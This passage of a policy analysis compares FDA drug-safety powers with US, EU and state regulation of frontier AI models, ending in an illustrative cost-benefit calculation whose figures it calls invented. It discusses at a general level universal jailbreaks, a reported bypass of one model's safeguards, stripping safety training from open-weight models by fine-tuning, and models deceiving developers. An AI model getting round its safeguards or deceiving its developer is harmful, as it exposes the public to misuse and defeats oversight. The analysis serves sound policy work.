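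- It can order a study of a serious risk if reports of side effects and its own monitoring of health records would not be enough. It can order a clinical trial only if a simpler study would not be enough.
- It can tell a company to add a new risk to the label. The company has 30 days to propose wording or object, and if the two sides can't agree, the FDA can order the change.
- It can fine a company up to $250,000 per violation and $1 million per proceeding. If the company ignores a warning, the fine doubles every 30 days, up to $1 million for each period and $10 million in all. (These are the 2007 amounts, before inflation adjustments.)

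A company that ignored the FDA would take about a year to reach the $10 million limit on fines, which is a small fraction of what Opana ER earned Endo in a year. The law also forbids a company to sell a drug while violating a REMS or an order for a study. This ban is a much stronger threat, but enforcing it would also take the drug away from patients.

Drug manufacturers have some duties even without an order. They must report within 15 days any side effect that is both serious and unexpected, according to the National Academies, and must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant new hazard.

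### Where the FDA's power stops

The states, not the FDA, license doctors, and the Drug Enforcement Administration registers those who prescribe controlled drugs. The FDA can make a manufacturer cut off a doctor who breaks a program's rules, but it can't discipline the doctor.

This indirect control has had mixed results. The National Academies cite a study of bosentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, in which many patients did not get the liver tests that the drug's REMS required. They also cite a rigorous study of eltrombopag, a drug that raises platelet counts, in which the drug's REMS reduced prescribing for unapproved uses. An AI regulator could have an easier task, because a developer that hosts its own model can block a request or close an account without relying on a doctor or pharmacist.

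Withdrawing a drug against the manufacturer's wishes is also slow, because the FDA must first offer a hearing. In October 2020, the FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The manufacturer refused, and the FDA made its final decision in April 2023. The slow process helps explain why the FDA, before starting formal proceedings, asked Endo to remove Opana ER.

Two routes are faster. The US health secretary can suspend a drug at once if it is an imminent hazard, as the secretary did with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. Since 2018, the FDA has also been able to order a recall of a controlled drug, such as an opioid, that is likely to cause serious harm. Congress added that power the year after Endo agreed to withdraw Opana ER.

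### Voluntary testing in the United States

President Trump signed an executive order on AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It set up a much weaker process than the vetting "just like an FDA drug" that, according to Just Security, one of his economic advisers had suggested. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

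The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license. It also gives nobody a right to sue, so a developer can't use it to challenge a delay, and the public can't use it to demand a test.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the process would miss important risks if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model were too narrow, or the review were too short. A 30-day limit is much shorter than the FDA's standard drug review, which takes ten months. The shorter limit is reasonable for a product that competitors may match within months, but it leaves little time to repeat tests after a developer changes its safeguards.

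Officials completed the detailed framework around the beginning of August. It leaves out open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But a developer can't withdraw an open model after release, so a voluntary test before release would be more valuable for open models than for hosted ones.

### Export controls as a recall power

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power to stop Anthropic from offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreigners. It issued an "is-informed" letter without first holding a hearing. S&P Global describes these letters as formal, private notices that a company needs an additional export license.

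It is doubtful that export law reaches this far. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States, but a customer of a hosted model receives its answers, not the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers whether the department could have treated each answer as the export, but the letter required a license for the models and identified no particular answers. The essay adds that the department's export bureau has said potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. Anthropic complied at once and the controls lasted 18 days, so the episode didn't settle the question.

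The letter worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not check its users' nationality. A developer that could check might respond to the same letter by blocking foreigners and continuing to serve Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told Congress that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit. Anthropic reported that CAISI later praised the original safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account without seeing CAISI's first assessment. The administration told CAISI that month to stop publishing reviews of models while officials carried out the executive order, according to a newspaper report cited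 by Gizmodo. The FDA, by contrast, published its reviewers' doubts about the new OxyContin and the minutes of its advisers' meetings.

### The argument that this is licensing

Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. He makes the case at length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration's steps together let it decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, though no single step amounts to licensing.

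His best evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned a public launch, but on June 26, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, it released the model only to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a public launch. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*.

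The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank that strongly opposes the administration, and Conner's article warns of political favoritism but doesn't show that it has happened. But the Foundation for American Innovation, which is not an opponent of the president, made the same licensing argument about the executive order in *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay published the day OpenAI limited its launch.

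The argument describes the summer of 2026 well. A company that has seen a competitor lose its main product overnight will probably agree to a request from the same officials. But OpenAI might have agreed anyway, and two cases don't establish a permanent system. This kind of licensing also lacks protections that drug companies have under the FDA. A drug company knows the legal standard for approval, gets reasons for a refusal and can go to court. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants Congress to require disclosure and court review.

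### A framework the public can't read

The administration has not published the framework. According to The Next Web, an official told reporters in August that the tests and the threshold for coverage were classified but the framework wasn't. The official added that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text and the legal basis for it under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued on September 1. One of the group's reasons was that nobody outside the executive branch can check how officials choose which models to approve, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement about the request that month, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to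 Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's October 30 reply. Officials had found 30 records totaling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework, and withheld them all. They withheld the framework partly under a national security exemption that normally covers only classified information. That conflicts with what the official said in August, unless someone later classified all or part of the document.

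Another 28 of the records were messages informing AI companies which trusted partners had been cleared for early access to a model. This supports Conner's claim that officials help decide who gets a model first, although that was openly part of the executive order's plan.

Even the companies may struggle to follow the rules. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, reports that industry participants were essentially relying on memory of what officials had shown them. It also reports that the framework has no process for companies to tell the public about real-world incidents a model causes before release. It is hard for a company to show that it has met the conditions if it can't reread them, and outsiders can't tell when it has broken them.

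### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations belongs to this group. Since August 2025, these developers have had to test their models, including by attacking them, and reduce any serious large-scale risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

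A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. A developer that signs it agrees to write a safety framework and give the AI Office a report on each new model, normally by the time the model goes on sale. Its safeguards must be robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks. It must also monitor the model after release and give some outside researchers access to study it. The deadline for a first report of an incident depends on the harm:

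| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

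The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to strengthen its safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than the FDA can impose for violating a REMS. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this delay does not apply to Fable 5 or GPT-6.

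The Commission's powers are too new to have much of a record. The FDA issued no fines over fentanyl despite years of bad reports, so the Commission may not use its powers promptly either.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

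The law makes some voluntary promises enforceable, because a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. But the developer writes the framework, and a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A jailbreak alone is not a reportable incident under the law. The definition mostly covers events that have already hurt someone, along with cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 would probably not have qualified. The law could also miss a dangerous model that took relatively little computing power to train, because coverage depends on the amount of computation rather than on the model's abilities.

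New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its duties are similar, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the penalty rises to as much as $3 million for repeated violations. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not.

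Congress could override both laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill from June that would do so for three years.

### The powers compared

| Power | FDA, over drugs | US government, over AI | European Union, over AI | California and New York, over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand evidence before release | Yes, and it can refuse approval | No; developers may offer access for up to 30 days | Yes, but a developer can launch without approval | Only a published report |
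| Order studies after release | Yes | No | It can test the model itself and demand information and further safeguards | No |
| Punish missed conditions | Fines, and a ban on sales | No penalty in the executive order | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover | Penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeats in New York |
| Stop sales | Yes, usually after offering a hearing | Only indirectly, through export controls | Yes | No |

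The American government's position is unusual because it has shown that it can stop sales but has no power to order a study. When a safeguard is in doubt, it can make a private request or shut the model down, but it can't let sales continue while requiring the developer to answer a specific question by a fixed date. That power might have been enough for Fable 5 in June.

A bill in Congress would strengthen only the power to stop sales. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, was still trying to get it passed in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

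### Conditions that rest on a promise

When the government let Fable 5 return, Anthropic made four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help with the tests.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the repairs, and show them its threat reports before publication.
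- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant" amount of computing power.
- It will work with the government and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Anthropic's announcement sets no deadlines, amounts or penalties, and doesn't specify who decides whether a jailbreak is significant. The passage The Jerusalem Post quotes from Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter lifting the controls is just as general. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, work "diligently" with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. In the FDA's terms, these conditions are closer to postmarketing commitments than requirements.

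European law imposes some similar requirements. Anthropic must report a serious incident to the AI Office, and under the code it may have to update its report on a model if a jailbreak undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. But no such law enforces Anthropic's promise to warn American officials about a jailbreak before anyone is hurt.

Several other conditions also depend mainly on the developer. No American law requires Anthropic to keep its logs for 30 days, limit a testing firm to 75 users of Mythos 5 or use its new scale for jailbreaks. OpenAI sets its own rules for who may use GPT-6 Cyber. California could penalize a breach only if the company had put the rule in its published framework. Anthropic has already relaxed the 30-day rule for some customers. A drug manufacturer would need the FDA's approval to loosen a REMS in the same way.

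Anthropic says the rules "should be codified in strong regulation and applied equally" to all the leading developers. The request is sensible, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in binding its competitors to commitments it has already made. If Anthropic broke one of its June promises, the government could send another export-control letter. The letter could take a model away from customers again, but it would not make the company finish a test or hand over its records.

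## Where does the comparison between drugs and AI break down?

The comparison is weakest on who gets harmed. People who abuse an opioid mostly endanger themselves, while one person who misuses an AI model could hurt thousands of strangers. AI developers also have an easier job in one respect, because they can fix a hosted model within days, while drug makers can't change a tablet after a pharmacy has sold it.

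### Proposals for an FDA for AI

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for AI, under which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted tests of its safety. It opens with the FDA's history. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic without testing whether it was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

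The details of the proposal come mainly from how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A regulator would authorize the training of any model above a certain size. While the model trained, the regulator would list the requirements for its release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. *Certified Safe* counts writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments among the main challenges, and both remain unsolved for misuse safeguards.

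Javorsky argues in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that the FDA ended a race to the bottom among drug companies, because a company could no longer gain an advantage by skipping safety tests. The AI Now Institute, which studied the FDA in 2024 for lessons about AI, also values the information the agency produces. The FDA makes companies document their products, publishes much of what it receives, and adds its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the company's.

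In May 2026, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of releasing models only after they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Two weeks later, President Trump postponed a planned executive order hours before he was due to sign it, although the draft made testing voluntary (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). Görgen thinks the comparison was misleading anyway, because the draft gave classified testing to the National Security Agency, whereas the FDA is a civilian regulator that publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court. The order Trump signed in June kept the classified tests.

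The dispute over Claude Fable 5 led some opponents of an FDA for AI to see advantages in a formal process. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" but argues that the government's improvised approach might be worse. The FDA at least has to base its decisions on technical grounds and specific risks. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, wants mandatory vetting of the most capable models. Shibu (2026), in *He Helped Create Modern AI*, reports that Geoffrey Hinton called in October for an FDA-style approval system. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that industry and the administration might settle instead on something like FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

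### The cost of delay

Critics of the FDA model argue that slow approval also kills people. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* cites the heart drug propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The FDA did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to this and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. It adds that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be obsolete in 10 to 15 months.

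That contrast exaggerates the problem, because the 10 to 15 years include laboratory work and trials as well as the FDA's review. But even the standard ten-month review would take up most of a model's commercial life and delay every use of the model, including the many unrelated to hacking or biology.

### Accidents and deliberate abuse

In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, Schons, a physician who has worked on clinical trials, points out that these trials test whether a drug is safe for the patients who take it, not how someone might use it against other people. AI developers can therefore learn a great deal from drug companies about detecting accidents, but they have to look elsewhere for protection against attackers.

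Testing for most drugs doesn't cover deliberate abuse. Opioids are a partial exception, because abuse-deterrent tablets are tested for how well they resist tampering and how much people like the drug's effects.

Even so, AI developers face stronger opponents than drug makers do. Someone who crushes a tablet usually wants the drug for immediate use. A criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service can spend months looking for a way past a model's safeguards, and it has good reason to keep a successful method secret.

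### Copying a jailbreak and repairing a model

Instructions for defeating a tablet's tamper resistance can spread online as easily as a jailbreak, but everyone who follows them still has to obtain a tablet, tamper with it and risk an overdose to get a few hours' supply of one drug. A universal jailbreak gives everyone who copies it access to a whole class of blocked abilities, which they can use as often as they like until the developer notices. An AI safeguard can therefore fail for everyone at once, which makes a leaked jailbreak much more dangerous than leaked tampering instructions.

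Safeguards are much easier to repair in AI models than in drugs. When people learned to inject the new Opana ER, Endo could not fix the tablets it had already sold. A developer that learns of a jailbreak can retrain its classifiers and protect every user of its hosted model.

The developer still has to be quicker than the attackers. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes a model's safeguards useless. With the example numbers they chose, the risk took three months to rise above the developer's limit, so a promise to fix such jailbreaks within one month was enough. This result depends on attackers needing weeks or months of help from the model. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't work well for harm that an attacker could cause in a few days, which probably includes some cyberattacks.

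Approving a fixed product also works poorly for AI because developers repair their safeguards often. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), European and British regulators let a company make a minor change to an approved medicine after notifying them, but the company needs approval for a change that could affect safety. An AI developer might change its classifiers every day, and some of those changes could weaken them. A regulator could not review each change in time to be useful, so it would have to judge how well the developer tests and repairs its safeguards, then check the results regularly.

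### The size of the worst case

Drug harm usually accumulates one patient at a time. Opioids have killed hundreds of thousands of Americans, but each misused tablet endangers only one or a few people. A regulator can therefore count overdoses, estimate a rate and act before most of the harm occurs, though the FDA often acted late.

This method fails for the worst kinds of AI misuse. Schons notes that drug developers usually plan for thousands of deaths at most, which is about where AI experts begin to call a risk catastrophic. If one attack could kill that many people, a regulator can't wait for several before calculating a rate.

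Developers now typically ask a few experts to try to get dangerous help from a model. Schons proposes testing on the scale of drug trials instead. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 teams could succeed, a developer would need about 3,000 teams to try and all to fail. If each team spent $1 million, the test would cost $3 billion, about 100 times as much as a large drug trial.

Cheaper tests with amateurs are more realistic, but the statistics would mean less than they do for a drug. A drug that harms 1 patient in 1,000 leaves the other 999 no worse off, but if 1 team in 1,000 finds and publishes a universal jailbreak, the other 999 can use it too. A low failure rate in testing is reassuring only if the developer can also find and block a leaked jailbreak quickly.

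### Harm to people who never used the product

Most people who die of an opioid overdose took the opioid themselves, whereas the victims of a cyberattack or an engineered virus made with an AI model's help would mostly be people who had never used the model. Schons overstates this difference by writing that drugs have "little to no history" of harming people who don't take them. Isotretinoin taken during pregnancy can harm the baby, and the injection of Opana ER was linked to an HIV outbreak.

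Drug programs can often rely on the patient's own interest in staying alive, as with clozapine's blood tests. An attacker has no such reason to cooperate with an AI developer, and this changes how well safeguards work.

The comparison also breaks down over who should judge the risk. A patient with severe pain can reasonably accept a dangerous drug, but a programmer who values a powerful model can't accept the risk of a blackout on behalf of a city. An AI regulator that considered only a product's intended users, as Canada's drug regulator did, would ignore nearly all the harm from misuse.

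Drugs also have a second set of gatekeepers in doctors, who must act in their patients' interest. AI Now argues that doctors have protected people when the FDA's review was too weak. Most AI customers have no equivalent, although vetting for trusted access adds a gatekeeper for the riskiest models. The fentanyl program is a reason not to expect too much from either kind of gatekeeper, since many doctors in it prescribed the drugs to patients whom a single dose could kill.

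### Evidence of benefits

Before the FDA approves a drug, the company has to show in trials that the drug works for a particular condition. AI developers don't have to show that a model benefits anyone, and AI Now says clear evidence of specific benefits is lacking. A regulator would struggle to judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks if nobody had measured the benefits.

In practice, the difference in evidence of benefit is smaller than it looks. The evidence for opioids has gaps too, both for Zohydro ER and for long-term use in general. Some benefits of AI can be counted, such as the serious software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found and maintainers repaired.

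The bigger difficulty is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that testing a model on its own can miss harm that appears only when someone uses it in a particular setting. Benefits also depend on the setting. A regulator that demanded proof for every use would block much harmless work. It could more easily ask only about the restricted ability, for instance whether defenders given a model's hacking skills fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

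### Open-weight models as substitutes

When a hosted model refuses a request, the person can often turn to an open-weight model. Because some attackers will get similar help elsewhere, the hosted model's safeguard prevents less harm, and its failure also adds less.

Researchers call the added harm marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge open-weight models by marginal risk, meaning how much a release raises or lowers a risk compared with existing alternatives. The same test makes sense for a hosted model whose safeguards someone might break, and Anthropic uses it in its severity scale for jailbreaks.

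Open-weight models are effective substitutes because users can remove their safeguards permanently. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that training a model on a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. An attacker can have the model write the examples, and people with no technical skill can then download the altered version. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Many attackers don't need to modify a model, since simple jailbreaks worked on DeepSeek's model nearly every time.

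The best open models have also come close to the best hosted ones. They trailed by less than a year in November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), and by only a few months in October 2026, according to a magazine article summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026). The summary also describes a report in which Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, an open model from its Chinese competitor Z.ai, poses a major risk of cyberattacks. If Anthropic is right, its own safeguards can't do much to keep attackers from the skills that GLM-5.3 already offers.

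Open models are imperfect substitutes. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, note that the largest ones take considerable computing power and expertise to run and modify. So a teenager with a laptop may have fewer alternatives than a criminal gang. But an attacker may prefer a weaker open model because no developer can read the requests or close the account. Some OxyContin users switched to heroin, which was more dangerous to them, whereas an attacker who switches to an open model may get worse help but becomes much harder to detect.

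### Can a government remove the substitutes?

The FDA blocked generic copies of the original OxyContin but could do nothing similar about heroin. A ban on dangerous open models would probably work much the same way. Tech Policy Press's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that most users get these models through download sites or rented computers, which American law can regulate. Ordinary companies would obey, and the models would become harder to find.

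A ban would least affect the people most determined to cause harm, who could keep copies they had already downloaded or use services abroad. This is why the article also calls for cooperation with China. A ban would also take the models away from defenders, who can run them on their own computers to look for flaws without sending private data to another company.

Developers can do more before a release. Tse and colleagues say Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Waiting for the results gives the developer a last chance to stop the release.

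### Where the argument from substitutes stops

The argument from substitutes doesn't apply to abilities that no open model has. GPT-6 Astra's skill at exploiting unknown flaws without human guidance may be one. If no open model can match it, the safeguards on the hosted model are the main barrier between attackers and that ability, and breaking them accounts for nearly all the harm that follows.

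Testers have to compare models on the particular dangerous task, because general rankings can't show whether a substitute exists. An open model may match a hosted one in ordinary programming and still be much worse at writing exploits. The gap may be wider in biology, because some developers could remove dangerous material from their training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data were much harder to turn to harmful use afterward. Filtering is not a complete defense, since a user can still supply the missing information from elsewhere.

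The comparison also goes out of date quickly. If open models gain a dangerous ability four months after a hosted model does, the hosted model's safeguards protect people from it for about four months. That delay can still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that security researchers think defenders with the best hosted models may have an advantage over attackers who rely on open ones.

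Comparing each new model with the latest substitute can also hide a large total increase in risk. If ten releases each raise the risk by 5 percent over the one before, the risk ends up 63 percent higher than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). Tse and colleagues recommend that developers review the cumulative trend as well as each release. Comparing the risk from every new model with the risk on a fixed earlier date would make that trend visible.

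### A worked example

A simplified version of the calculation by Clymer and colleagues shows how the worst case and the available substitutes affect a decision:

added harm = attempts × chance of a bypass before detection × (harm with the model − harm with the best substitute)

An attacker who fails to get past the safeguards uses the substitute instead, so only successful bypasses add harm.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose 100 groups attempt a serious cyberattack each year, and 2 percent get past the safeguards and finish before the developer stops them. Suppose also that the model provides $100 million a year more in benefits than the products people would otherwise use.

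| Situation | Average harm per attack with the model | Average harm per attack with the best substitute | Added harm per year | Do benefits exceed added harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacks only | $5 million | $4 million | $2 million | Yes |
| The model also lets 1 attack in 100 cause a $10 billion blackout | $105 million | $4 million | $202 million | No |
| An open model appears that can do 90 percent as much damage | $105 million | $94.5 million | $21 million | Yes |

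If a blackout is possible, releasing the model is no longer justified, even though the safeguards are as strong as before. To justify the release, the developer would have to cut the chance of a bypass from 2 percent to just under 1 percent. Once the open model is available, release is justified again.

In the second reversal, the hosted model adds less harm only because the world around it has become much more dangerous. Before the open model appeared, attackers without access to the hosted model caused $400 million of harm a year (100 × $4 million). Afterward, they cause $9.45 billion a year (100 × $94.5 million).

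The speed of repair matters most when the possible harm is large and no substitute exists. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak in the blackout case and the chance of a bypass rises to 50 percent. The added harm is then about $97 million a week, so if the developer takes a week to fix the problem, the harm offsets nearly a year's worth of benefits. If the fix takes a day, the added harm is about $14 million.

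The result depends heavily on the share of attacks that cause a blackout, which nobody can measure well. If that share were 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 100, the added harm would be $22 million and the benefits would easily exceed it. The calculation also assumes that the release doesn't attract more attackers, but a published jailbreak might well attract them.

Finally, a 1 percent chance of a $10 billion disaster counts the same in an average as a certain loss of $100 million. A government might reasonably refuse to take that risk even when the average looks acceptable, especially since the model's customers would receive most of the benefits and other people would suffer most of the losses.
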